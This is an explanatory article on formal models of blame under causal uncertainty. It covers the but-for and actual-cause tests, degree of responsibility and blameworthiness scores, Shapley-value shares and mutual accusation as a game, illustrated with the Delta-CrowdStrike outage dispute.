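# Blame when causes are uncertain: formal models and what they predict about mutual accusation

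## The two questions and the concepts needed to answer them

Formal models of blame are mathematical methods for working out how responsible each of several agents is for a bad outcome. They draw on work by philosophers and computer scientists that analyzes causation through counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. They also draw on game theory, which economists and mathematicians developed to study choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Courts and accident investigators face the problem of dividing responsibility when several parties contributed to a failure and nobody can say exactly what each one contributed. *Causal ambiguity* is uncertainty about who did what, how actions produced the outcome, or what would have happened otherwise.

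### One outage, two lawsuits

On 19 July 2024 the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike released a defective software update that crashed about 8.5 million computers. Most airlines were back to normal after the weekend. Delta Air Lines, a CrowdStrike customer, cancelled an estimated 7,000 flights in five days, compared with about 1,500 at United Airlines. Delta put its loss at more than $500 million. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *One year after travel meltdown, Delta-CrowdStrike dispute far from over* (2025) describes both companies' arguments. Delta argues that the update would have crashed any computer CrowdStrike tried it on, so a single test would have caught the fault. CrowdStrike's lawyer admits the fault but denies that it caused Delta's losses, arguing that Delta had "vastly underinvested in its critical infrastructure". He put CrowdStrike's liability at less than $10 million, according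 to Fortune's *Delta CrowdStrike clash over 500 million IT outage blame* (2024). The companies sued each other on the same Friday in October 2024, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *CrowdStrike strikes back against Delta with a lawsuit of its own* (2024).

A court can ask how much of the loss each company should bear. An observer in July 2024 might instead have asked whether the two companies would accuse each other. A change in the answer to one question need not change the answer to the other. CrowdStrike sent the same faulty update to its other customers, but a year later Delta was still the only customer that had sued for damages. Delta had lost far more than its competitors, which may explain the suit, but that explanation depends on what Delta stood to recover as well as on what CrowdStrike did. Official findings also do not settle who accuses whom. In June 2026 the US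 government closed its investigation of Delta without seeking penalties, according to Reuters' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown* (2026), but passengers' class actions against both companies remained pending, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026).

### Where causal ambiguity comes from

Some of the ambiguity in this dispute concerns actions that outsiders did not see, such as how CrowdStrike prepared the update and how Delta responded to offers of help. CrowdStrike and Microsoft say Delta refused their offers, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*.

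Mechanisms can be unknown even when the actions are public. Everyone agrees that the outage crippled Delta's crew-tracking system. Delta's chief executive said the airline suffered most because it depended on CrowdStrike and Microsoft far more than its competitors did, but CrowdStrike disputes this.

Counterfactuals can also be unknown. For example, nobody can observe how many flights Delta would have cancelled that weekend with newer systems. United's 1,500 cancellations are some evidence, but United is a different airline with a different network.

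*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) needs only two kinds of uncertainty, one about the background facts and one about the equations that turn those facts into outcomes. In its models, the facts and equations together determine every counterfactual, so doubt about what would have happened always comes from doubt about one or the other. Counterfactual uncertainty still deserves its own name, because a party can know everything that happened without knowing the part of the equations that determines what would have happened otherwise, and lawyers often argue about that part.

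### Causal models and the but-for test

A causal model consists of variables and equations. *Exogenous* variables stand for background factors that the model leaves unexplained. *Endogenous* variables, such as whether someone acts or whether the damage occurs, each have an equation that gives their value in terms of the other variables. The models here have no feedback loops, so the values of the exogenous variables (the *context*) and the equations together determine the value of every endogenous variable.

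An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value. The modeller replaces that variable's equation with the chosen value, leaves the other equations unchanged and recomputes. This gives counterfactuals an exact meaning. To find what would have happened if an agent had not acted, the modeller sets the agent's action to "no" and reads off the outcome.

The *but-for test*, familiar from law, applies this once. An action is a but-for cause of an outcome if both occurred and the outcome would not have occurred under some other setting of the action. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) illustrates the test with a forest fire. Lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. If the forest burns only when both happen, removing either one prevents the fire, so both are but-for causes. The Delta case has the same structure if a loss of $500 million required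 both a bad update and an airline that was slow to recover. Each company would then be right that the other was a cause of the loss.

Now suppose that either the lightning or the match is enough to start the fire. Removing either one alone would still leave a fire, so neither is a but-for cause, even though the fire must have had a cause. Cases with a backup cause raise a similar difficulty, and the standard example involves two children and a bottle.

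### Suzy, Billy and the actual-cause test

Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the place where the bottle stood. Most people call Suzy's throw the cause, yet it fails the but-for test, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway.

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl designed a more permissive test for such cases. Halpern's modified version has three conditions. Let X be a variable, or a set of variables, with the actual value x. Then X = x is an *actual cause* of an outcome, in a given model and context, if:

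- **AC1.** X = x and the outcome both actually occurred.
- **AC2.** There is some set W of other variables such that, if we hold W at its actual values and change X to some other value, the outcome does not occur.
- **AC3.** X is minimal: no smaller part of X would satisfy AC2 by itself.

When W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test, so every but-for cause is also an actual cause. When W is not empty, the modeller may hold other parts of the situation fixed, but only as they actually were. In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Pass (2025) summarize this by saying that A is an actual cause of B if A is a but-for cause of B conditional on some true fact.

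To run the test on the bottle, we need variables for the throws, the hits, and the shattering. Suzy's rock hits if she throws. Billy's rock hits if he throws and Suzy's rock has not already hit. The bottle shatters if either rock hits. In the table, 1 means yes and 0 means no.

| Run of the model | Suzy throws | Billy throws | Suzy's rock hits | Billy's rock hits | Bottle shatters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
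| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw; Billy's rock still misses | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy does not throw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second row shows the failed but-for test. In the third row, we freeze "Billy's rock hits" at 0, its actual value, and remove Suzy's throw. The bottle survives, so AC2 holds. AC1 holds because Suzy threw and the bottle broke, and AC3 holds automatically because the proposed cause is a single variable. Since all three conditions hold, Suzy's throw is an actual cause of the bottle breaking.

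Billy's throw fails the same test, because the bottle shatters without it whichever true facts we freeze. Freezing "Suzy's rock hits" at 0 would make his throw decisive, but the rules forbid that because her rock did hit. The two throws together are not a cause either. The pair satisfies AC2, since the bottle survives if neither child throws, but AC3 rules the pair out because Suzy's throw satisfies AC2 alone.

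The same test has a different result for the fire that either the lightning or the match could have started. No single change prevents the fire, whatever true facts we freeze, but removing both the lightning and the match does. The pair is the cause, and Halpern calls each member *part of a cause*. This category is useful in a dispute between two contributors because neither can point to the other as the whole explanation.

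The verdict depends on which variables the modeller includes. Without the two "rock hits" variables in the bottle story, Suzy and Billy become interchangeable, like the lightning and the match. Halpern also shows that adding a variable can break this kind of symmetry. If the fire model includes a variable for "the match fell and there was no lightning", and the forest burns if there is lightning or that variable is 1, the lightning becomes the only cause. By symmetry, a variable for "lightning and no match" makes the match the only cause. All these models make the same predictions about when the forest burns, so two parties can agree on every such prediction and still each have a model in which the other is the sole cause. Halpern regards this dependence as a virtue because the choice of variables expresses what we care about in the mechanism, but in a lawsuit the parties also disagree about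 what to care about.

Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, reject the verdict on Suzy and Billy as an account of responsibility. The fact held fixed in the third row, that Billy's rock misses, is nobody's choice. They compare the children to two assassins who shoot the same victim at the same moment, neither knowing of the other. Physics determines whose bullet arrives first, but we would still hold both responsible. I think they are right about the assassins, but their argument is less damaging to Halpern's test, which only has to identify whose bullet killed the victim. Someone can accept that answer and still want both shooters punished. Responsibility is then measured by scores such as the degree of responsibility, which Chockler and Halpern built on the causal test in *Responsibility and Blame*.

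### Beliefs, strategies and equilibrium

So far the model and the context have been known. An *epistemic state* represents uncertainty about them as a probability distribution over the causal situations that someone considers possible. Suppose the children heard one crack and did not see whose rock made it. The two candidate contexts are that Suzy's rock arrived first and that Billy's did. Suzy gives 60% probability to Billy's rock having arrived first, and Billy gives 60% to Suzy's, so each sincerely thinks the other probably broke the bottle.

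Blame depends on whose beliefs we use and when they were held. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner judge blameworthiness by beliefs held before the act. Sometimes the relevant beliefs are those the agent should have had. For example, we blame a drunk driver even if the driver sincerely thought the drive was safe. An accuser, by contrast, acts on beliefs formed after the damage, using whatever evidence has survived.

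Game theory adds choices to the beliefs. A *strategy* is a complete plan for what a player will do, possibly at random, in every position they might face. Positions the player cannot tell apart form one *information set*, and the plan must be the same for all of them. If Billy cannot see whether Suzy has thrown, he can only plan to throw, not to throw, or to toss a coin to decide. If he can see her, he can plan to throw only when she does not. Baier and her co-authors complain that the usual telling of the rock story leaves out whether Billy can see Suzy, which plainly affects how we judge him.

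A *Nash equilibrium* is a list of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own. It predicts behaviour under given payoffs, but the result need not be fair, or even good for the players.

### Dividing blame between two parties

The *Shapley value* is a rule for dividing a total among the members of a group. Imagine the members joining one at a time, record how much each adds on arrival, and average over every possible order of joining. For n agents, the share of agent j is

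$$\text{share}_j=\sum_{S\ni j}\frac{(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S)-v(S\setminus\{j\})\bigr]$$

S runs over all groups containing j, and v(S) is the amount that belongs to group S. The bracketed term is the amount j adds to the group, and the fraction is the proportion of joining orders in which j's arrival completes exactly that group.

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, use this rule to divide a group's blame. They warn that their notion matches at best one of the ways people use the word. For an invented example, let v measure how far a group could have lowered the probability of a disaster, and leave costs aside. A software vendor acting alone could have lowered it by 0.6, an airline acting alone by 0.2, and the two together by 0.9. There are two orders of joining:

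| Order of joining | Vendor adds | Airline adds |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor, then airline | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Airline, then vendor | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.25 |

The shares sum to 0.9, the amount for the whole group. This is the *fixed total* property. If the total stays at 0.9, one person's share can fall only if someone else's rises.

### Accusations as arrows

An accusation is an act, which we can draw as an arrow from accuser to accused. An *accusation circle* is a chain of accusations that returns to the agent who began it. When two agents accuse each other, the circle has length two, and we call this *mutual recrimination*. If A accuses B, B accuses C and C accuses A, the circle has length three. Delta and CrowdStrike form a circle of length two. The passengers suing both companies add arrows but no new circle, unless one of the companies blames the passengers. An arrow shows only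 that someone made the accusation, which may be true, false or partly true.

Allocating blame means dividing it into shares based on causal facts or beliefs about them. Making an accusation is a different act, which an agent chooses to do in front of some audience and despite some downside, so the shares alone are not enough to predict who will accuse. The two acts can still influence each other. For instance, *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a method for computing Nash equilibria among agents who care about both their rewards and the responsibility allocated to them.

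An invented game shows that two firms' shares of blame can stay the same while their decision to accuse each other changes. The firms are in identical positions and have jointly caused a loss of 12, so the Shapley value assigns 6 to each. A judge also charges each firm 6, unless only one accuses the other, in which case the accused pays 10 and the accuser pays 2. Making an accusation costs 1. A firm whose rival accuses it pays 7 if it accuses back and 10 if it keeps quiet. A firm whose rival keeps quiet pays 3 if it accuses and 6 if it does not. Accusing is cheaper either way, so in the only Nash equilibrium both firms accuse and each pays 7, although each would have paid 6 if both had kept quiet. If an accusation costs 5 instead of 1, a firm pays 11 for accusing back and 10 for keeping quiet, and it pays 7 for accusing a quiet rival and 6 for keeping quiet too. Both firms then keep quiet,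 although each one's share of the blame is still 6.

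## Scoring one agent: causation, belief and cost

The actual-cause test determines only whether an act caused a loss. When two parties dispute a loss, both may have caused it, and comparing them requires a numerical score. In 2004 Chockler and Halpern proposed a score for how close an act came to being decisive. In 2018 Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner proposed a score for how much the agent believed it could have lowered the chance of the outcome, reduced according to the cost of doing so. The same act can receive the maximum score on one scale and zero on the other.

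### Counting the changes that make an act decisive

If Mr. B beats Mr. G 6–5 in an eleven-person vote, any one of Mr. B's six voters could have reversed the result by switching, so each is a but-for cause of his victory. If he wins 11–0, no single voter could have changed the result. But if five of the other ten had voted for Mr. G, the count would have been 6–5, and that voter could have reversed the result by switching.

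Chockler and Halpern turn the number of hypothetical switches into a score. Let k be the smallest number of other changes after which the outcome would depend on the agent's act. An act that is a cause has *degree of responsibility*

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

and an act that is not a cause has degree 0. After a 6–5 vote k is 0 and each majority voter scores 1. After an 11–0 vote k is 5 and each voter scores 1/6. People who voted for the loser score 0.

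The definition uses Halpern and Pearl's original causal test, which is more permissive than the modified one. The original test lets the modeller give other variables values they did not actually have, as long as the act would still have produced the outcome under those values. Each of the eleven voters is then individually a cause. Under the modified test, the cause of an 11–0 win is a set of six votes, and dividing 1 by the size of the set again gives 1/6.

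| Result | Changes needed (k) | Each winning voter's score | Sum of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 7–4 | 1 | 1/2 | 3.5 |
| 8–3 | 2 | 1/3 | 2.67 |
| 9–2 | 3 | 1/4 | 2.25 |
| 10–1 | 4 | 1/5 | 2 |
| 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 | 11/6, or about 1.83 |

The scores do not add up to a fixed total. Their sum is lower for a landslide than for a narrow win, even though more people voted for the winner. If one voter in the 11–0 election had defected, the score of each of the other ten would have risen from 1/6 to 1/5. The scores therefore cannot be used directly to divide a bill. By contrast, Mu and Najib's *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* uses the Shapley value to divide a set total. In its example, two vehicles meet at a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. Had both braked, the chance of a crash would have been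 0.12. The Shapley value assigns them 0.64 and 0.24, which sum to 0.88, the amount by which braking could have lowered the chance of a crash.

Because the scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, a party can't lower its own score just by showing that someone else also caused the loss. Suppose a software vendor and an airline each made a mistake, and the loss required both mistakes. Each scores 1. If the vendor proves that the airline's mistake was a but-for cause, the vendor's score stays at 1. To lower it, the vendor has to show that the airline's mistake would have caused the loss by itself.

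### Objections to dilution

Dilution gives odd results when we compare wrongdoers across cases. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock, and both rocks hit Ned's $100 bottle at the same instant. The children score 1/2 each if either rock alone would have broken the bottle, but 1 each if breaking it took both. So they score lower when each threw hard enough to do all the damage alone. This conflicts with a principle of American tort law, which Chockler and Halpern themselves cite, that a defendant's responsibility does not shrink because another wrongdoer also caused the injury. Under joint and several liability, Ned could collect the full $100 from Suzy if Billy couldn't pay.

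They respond by claiming less for the score, suggesting that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name because it measures how close an act came to being decisive. A court could accept 1/2 as a measure of that and still order Suzy to pay everything. The score also has some support from psychology. Chockler (2016) reports in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that it qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility.

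Criticality has its own problems, though. Someone who casts the only vote in a 1–0 election scores 1, and so does each of the hundred winning voters in a 100–99 election, who could fairly object that 99 others were just as critical. The size of a person's contribution also doesn't affect the score. Suppose one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch that can bear 999, another dumps 100 pounds, and the porch collapses. Chockler and Halpern write that each person's degree of responsibility is 1/2, but this looks like a slip. Removing either load would have saved the porch, so both acts are but-for causes and both score 1. A degree of 1/2 would be correct if the porch could bear only 99 pounds.

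To repair this, they give each variable a weight, then divide the weight of the agent's own act by the sum of that weight and the weight of the changes needed. On the weak porch, the two people now score 0.9 and 0.1. On the strong porch, no changes are needed and both still score 1, so weighting helps only where each act was a backup for the other.

Halpern's *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) calls counting changes "admittedly a naive definition" and offers several variants. One replaces 1/(k+1) with 1/2^k, which would cut each voter's score in the 11–0 election from 1/6 to 1/32. Another counts how many different changes would make an act decisive. Suppose one voter controls 8 votes and may split them, a second controls 3, and both back Mr. B. The smaller voter becomes decisive if the larger one splits 4–4, so k is 1 and the score under the original definition is 1/2. The score would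 be the same if the smaller voter had one vote and the larger had a thousand. But the larger voter could have voted in eight other ways, and only three of them make the smaller voter decisive (giving Mr. B three, four or five votes), so this variant gives the smaller voter 3/8. Halpern cites experimental evidence that people are sensitive to the number of ways as well as the number of changes, but he does not explore what else would follow from the variant.

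Others have taken up that suggestion. Triantafyllou and colleagues, in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022), also object that the original score leaves out how many different contingencies a cause has, and they propose an extended family of definitions. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives a graded score for probabilistic models. This score combines all the witnesses (the hypothetical settings in which the outcome depends on the act), while the original score uses only the nearest one.

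Another worry is that some hypothetical changes are too far-fetched to count. In the model where Suzy's rock arrives first, her throw becomes decisive if we hold fixed that Billy's rock missed. Nothing has to change, so k is 0 and Suzy scores 1. But this means imagining that Billy throws with perfect aim at an intact bottle and misses. Chockler and Halpern let the modeller rule out such settings. The nearest remaining possibility is that Billy does not throw. That is one change, so Suzy's score falls to 1/2. Billy scores 0 either way.

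Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock later replaced the list of permitted settings with a ranking of situations by how normal they are. A hypothetical situation now counts only if it is at least as normal as what happened. Halpern illustrates this with a hospital of 100 doctors, none of whom treats a sick patient. Without the ranking, a model that includes all the doctors makes each of them a cause of the continuing illness. Adding the ranking leaves only the doctor assigned to the patient as a cause, because doctors normally treat their own patients and not those assigned to others. Halpern concedes that a modeller can defeat any causal claim by ranking what happened as more normal than every situation that would establish the claim. Law and custom sometimes limit this choice. If a seat belt breaks in a crash, knowing whether it met the legal standard helps the modeller decide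 whether its failure was abnormal. Where no such standard exists, each side in a dispute can propose the ranking that suits it.

### Blame as expected responsibility

The degree of responsibility presupposes that everyone knows what happened and how the world works. To handle uncertainty, Chockler and Halpern take an average. The *degree of blame* is the expected degree of responsibility, given an epistemic state:

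$$\text{blame}=\sum_s \Pr(s)\times \text{responsibility in } s$$

where s runs over the causal situations that someone considers possible.

Ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. One rifle holds a live bullet, the other nine hold blanks, and nobody knows which rifle has the live bullet. The marksman with the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1 for the death, and the others have 0. Each marksman believes there is a 1/10 probability that he has the live bullet, so each has degree of blame 1/10 × 1 + 9/10 × 0 = 1/10.

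Those ten scores sum to 1 only because the marksmen's beliefs are consistent with one another. If each were certain that his own rifle was loaded, each would have degree of blame 1 by his own beliefs, and the sum would be 10. The sum would be 0 if they were all certain they had blanks, even though the prisoner would still die. A marksman who is certain but wrong about his rifle can have responsibility 1 and blame 0, or the reverse.

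The average can also include degrees of responsibility between 0 and 1. Suppose that before throwing, Suzy thinks four situations are equally likely. If Billy has already broken the bottle, her responsibility will be 0. If their rocks hit together, it will be 1/2. If her rock hits first, or if Billy doesn't throw, it will be 1 in either case. Her degree of blame is therefore (0 + 1/2 + 1 + 1)/4, or 5/8.

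When the same sum is applied to beliefs held after the damage, two honest people who did the same thing can each find the other more to blame, even if both apply the definition correctly. In the single-crack example, suppose each child is 60% sure that the other's rock arrived first. The child whose rock arrived first has responsibility 1 and the other has 0. By Suzy's beliefs, Billy's degree of blame is therefore 0.6 and hers is 0.4, while Billy's beliefs give the reverse.

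### Probability, cost and the alternatives

Chockler and Halpern's scores ignore what else the agent could have done and the cost of doing it. Chockler and Halpern give the example of President Truman, who was plainly partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. To judge whether he acted wrongly, we also have to consider his alternatives and their likely results. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *degree of blameworthiness* includes alternatives and their costs.

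The calculation begins with a pair of actions, the one the agent took (a) and one it could have taken instead (a′). Using an epistemic state from before the act, the scorer finds the probability of the bad outcome under each and subtracts:

$$\delta(a,a')=\max\bigl(0,\ \Pr(\text{outcome if } a)-\Pr(\text{outcome if } a')\bigr)$$

If the alternative would have been no better, the difference is 0.

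Probability alone would be too harsh. Bob could have saved Tom's life by giving up his own, and he did nothing. The difference is 1, the largest possible, yet most people would not blame Bob. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore multiply the difference by a discount that depends on how much more the alternative would have cost. Cost can include effort, time, danger and emotional strain. If c(a) and c(a′) are the expected costs, the discount is

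$$\frac{N-\max(c(a')-c(a),\,0)}{N}$$

N is a number larger than the cost of any available action. The larger N is, the less an alternative's extra cost reduces the agent's blame. If the alternative costs no more than the action the agent took, cost does not reduce the blame at all.

Finally, the scorer repeats the calculation for every alternative and keeps the largest result:

$$\text{blameworthiness}_N(a)=\max_{a'}\ \delta(a,a')\times\frac{N-\max(c(a')-c(a),\,0)}{N}$$

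In an invented example, an airline keeps an old crew-scheduling system at a cost of 2. It believes that the next big software fault will lead to mass cancellations with probability 0.9. Replacing the system would cost 5, which is 3 more, and lower the probability to 0.3, a difference of 0.6. With N = 10, the discount is (10 − 3)/10 = 0.7, so the airline's degree of blameworthiness is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.

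Now add a third option, which is to retrain the staff. It also costs 2 and lowers the probability to 0.5. Measured against retraining, the airline scores 0.4 with no discount. Since 0.42 is larger, the overall score does not change. With another value of N it would:

| N | Compared with replacing the system | Compared with retraining staff | Blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
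| 10 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.58 |

So N affects both the size of the score and what the airline is blamed for. At N = 6 the airline is at fault for not retraining its staff, and at N = 10 for not buying a new system. In a lawsuit these would be different accusations that need different evidence.

The score is always for a particular outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine six people who will all die unless someone pulls a lever. If the person pulls it, five still die, but the sixth dies only with probability 0.2. Leaving cost aside, a person who does nothing has blameworthiness 0.8 for the sixth death and 0 for the other five, which nothing could have prevented. An airline could use the same reasoning to separate the cancellations any airline would have suffered from those that better preparation would have avoided.

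Blameworthiness does not depend on whether the act caused anything, or on whether the outcome occurred. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat blameworthiness as one ingredient of moral responsibility, alongside causation and intention. Leaving causation out also makes the score easier to compute. Finding a degree of responsibility requires a search through possible contingencies. Chockler and Halpern prove that finding it is at least as hard as solving NP-complete problems, for which nobody knows a fast general method. Computing blameworthiness takes time polynomial in the number of situations and actions considered, although that number can be very large.

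### Whose beliefs, which moment and which N

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula produces a number only after someone chooses the beliefs and sets N. The choice of beliefs matters a great deal in their example of a drunk driver who sincerely thought the drive was safe and then ran over a pedestrian.

We can use invented numbers to see how much depends on each choice. Suppose driving costs the driver nothing, while taking a taxi instead costs 2 and removes the risk of the driver hitting anyone. The driver puts the chance of an accident when driving at 0.01, but a sober person with the same facts would have put it at 0.2. After the accident, everyone knows that driving led to the injury and that taking the taxi would have avoided it, so the probability becomes 1 for driving and 0 for the taxi.

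| Beliefs used | N = 4 | N = 10 | N so large that cost hardly counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver's own, before the drive | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.01 |
| Those the driver ought to have had | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Those formed after the accident | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With these numbers, raising N from its lowest value to its highest doubles the score. Replacing the driver's beliefs with a sober person's multiplies it by 20, and adding hindsight multiplies it by another 5.

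One reason to use the beliefs the agent ought to have had is that otherwise an agent can avoid blame by staying ignorant. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a doctor who was too lazy to read a drug's warnings and prescribed it to a patient with a heart condition, who died. The doctor believed the drug was harmless, so the score based on the doctor's own beliefs is 0. A more practical reason is that it is hard to find out what anyone believed. Halpern notes in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that corporations and defendants often delete emails to hide what they knew.

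But someone must then decide how much the agent ought to have found out, and this is often what the parties dispute. Delta's claim that a single test would have exposed the faulty update is a claim about what CrowdStrike ought to have known before sending it. Chockler and Halpern describe the lawyer's job as convincing the court which epistemic state is appropriate. They add that different legal theories have relied on the agent's actual beliefs, the beliefs it should have had, and beliefs after the event.

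Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, extend the "ought" standard. They consider an AI system that makes decisions when it is confident and passes uncertain cases to a human reviewer. Suppose the system decides a case wrongly without asking the reviewer, who would have made the same mistake. Qi and colleagues still hold the system responsible, together with whoever designed the mechanism for flagging cases, because they argue that a responsible system should always assume that asking might help. This encourages systems to ask, but it also means that responsibility no longer depends on what the agent could have changed, which was the idea behind the score.

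The timing of the beliefs matters because scoring with hindsight does not distinguish a reckless driver from an unlucky one. If a careful, sober driver hits a child who runs into the road, the probabilities after the event are again 1 and 0, so with the same N and taxi fare the driver gets the same score as the drunk. Judged by reasonable beliefs before the drive, the careful driver scores close to 0. Under this prospective score, though, a drunk driver who gets home safely scores the same as one who kills somebody. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this for blameworthiness, which they describe as purely prospective. They cite the psychologist Fiery Cushman's finding that people judge how wrong an act was largely by the agent's state of mind, but judge how much punishment it deserves partly by what it caused.

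When somebody has to pay for a particular injury, blame should be assessed in hindsight. Chockler and Halpern discuss a farmer, Joe, whose insecticide raises his neighbour Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. A cold costs $300, so before anyone falls ill, Joe's spraying costs Glenn an expected $30 (10% of $300). Suppose Glenn then catches a cold. Of every 30 people who would catch one after spraying, 20 would have caught it anyway, so the probability that the spraying was a but-for cause is 1/3. That is Joe's degree of blame after the event, and it suggests damages of $100. The figure is higher because we now know that Glenn fell ill, although Joe has done nothing more.

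The remaining parameter, N, reflects how much weight the scorer thinks cost deserves, so it cannot be determined from evidence. If Bob's life has a cost of 100, then N = 101 gives Bob a score of about 0.01 for letting Tom die, and N = 1,000 gives 0.9. Because N must be larger than every cost, the formula cannot reduce Bob's score to zero, even if we think he should be completely excused.

Hammond and Belle (2018), in *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility*, had to pick values for N to build a working system. They surveyed people about variations on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill whoever is on the main track unless someone intervenes, and used the answers to estimate how much participants valued each life. In one comparison, about a hundred people stand on the main track, and the few people on the side track may be strangers or the chooser's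 own family. With N set to 1, raising the probability that the people on the side track are family from 0.3 to 0.6 lowers the blame for doing nothing from 0.153 to 0.110, because every intervention becomes more costly. If the chooser diverts the trolley, the blame for the family's deaths rises from 0.264 to 0.554. Both changes are in the expected direction, but Hammond and Belle did not ask participants how much blame they would assign, so the sizes are untested.

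For another calculation they set N at 1.1 times the largest cost. This rule makes the score depend on options that nobody would take. In the airline example with only the old and new systems, the largest cost is 5, so N would be 5.5 and the score would be 0.27. Adding a useless option that costs 50 and leaves the risk at 0.9 raises N to 55 and the airline's score to 0.57, although the airline has no new way to reduce the risk. Qi and colleagues avoid this problem by dropping N and allowing any discount between 0 and 1 that depends on the expected costs of the two actions compared, but the scorer then has to choose the whole discount function.

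### When the outcome would have happened anyway

The two scores differ most when an agent causes harm that would have happened anyway. In a story by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Jones poisons Smith. Unknown to Jones, Black was waiting nearby, ready to make him shoot Smith if he did not use the poison. If we hold fixed the fact that Black did not step in, Smith's death depends on the poison, so Jones's degree of responsibility is 1. But if the scorer uses beliefs on which Black was certain to succeed, Smith's chance of dying was 1 whatever Jones did, so Jones's blameworthiness is 0.

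Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable, and argue that real cases are never so certain. If Black had a 95% chance of succeeding, Jones's score would be 0.05 before any discount for cost. Jones would then get some blame, but 0.05 is still strangely low for a deliberate poisoner.

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, thinks the zero is unacceptable, and his example involves a group. Ten members of a trained firing squad shoot a victim, each of them certain that the others will fire. None can lower the chance of death by holding back, so none meets Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's condition and nobody is responsible. (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner notice a similar problem with fishermen who each expect the rest to overfish.)

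Blaming agents for failing to minimize the chance that *they* cause the outcome does not solve the problem. The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees had proposed a condition of this kind, and Beckers gives a case where it fails. Two assassins each control a switch, and either switch will set off a bomb. If only the first switch is on, the explosion runs through a detonator that works only because the second switch is off. The second assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that the first will turn his switch on. If the second assassin turns his own switch on, the bomb is certain to explode, and he is a cause only if the first switch is off, which has a 40% chance. If he leaves it off, the bomb has a 60% chance of exploding, and whenever it does, his leaving the switch off is one of the causes. If he were trying only to avoid being a cause, he would therefore turn the switch on and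 guarantee the explosion.

Beckers concludes that agents should first make the outcome as unlikely as possible, and then, among the actions that do equally well, choose one that is least likely to cause it. Call that action b. An agent who meets his conditions for responsibility and did a instead has degree of responsibility

$$\bigl[\Pr(\text{outcome if } a)-\Pr(\text{outcome if } b)\bigr]+\alpha\,\max\bigl(0,\ \Pr(a \text{ causes it})-\Pr(b \text{ causes it})\bigr)$$

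where α expresses how much the scorer cares about causing harm, apart from making it more likely. If the squad's bullets strike together, each member scores 0 on the first term and α on the second, so everyone is responsible. Now take two assassins whose bullets strike together, one reliable and one who rarely shoots. Say the reliable one expects the other to fire with probability 0.1, and the unreliable one expects the other to fire with probability 0.9. Both fire. The reliable assassin scores 0.9 + α and the unreliable one 0.1 + α, because only the reliable assassin had good reason to think that holding back would save the victim.

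This fixes the firing squad case but adds another free parameter and makes the result depend on which theory of causation the scorer accepts. Beckers rejects Halpern's theory. In one of Beckers's cases, A loads B's gun, B declines to shoot, and C shoots the prisoner because B did not. Halpern's modified test counts A's loading as part of a cause of the death, but under the test Beckers uses it is not a cause at all, because nobody fired the gun and so loading it contributed nothing.

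Beckers's squad members know what their shots will do, whereas *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) deals with groups whose members have imperfect information. It counts an agent as responsible only if the agent could have prevented the outcome using what it was able to know. Under this definition, some group decisions end in an *epistemic gap*, an outcome for which no member is responsible. The ten marksmen would be in that position if each could save the prisoner only by knowing whose rifle was loaded. Raising α would not change this, because they lacked the knowledge they needed to act differently.

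## Dividing a group's blame among its members

The members of a firing squad can each have a blameworthiness of zero for a death they caused together. Friedenberg and Halpern begin with a similar case in which nobody intends harm. A hundred fishermen live by a lake, and all the fish will die if at least ten of them overfish this year. Each fisherman thinks it very likely that ten or more others will overfish, in which case holding back would lose him income without saving the fish. So they all overfish, and the fish die.

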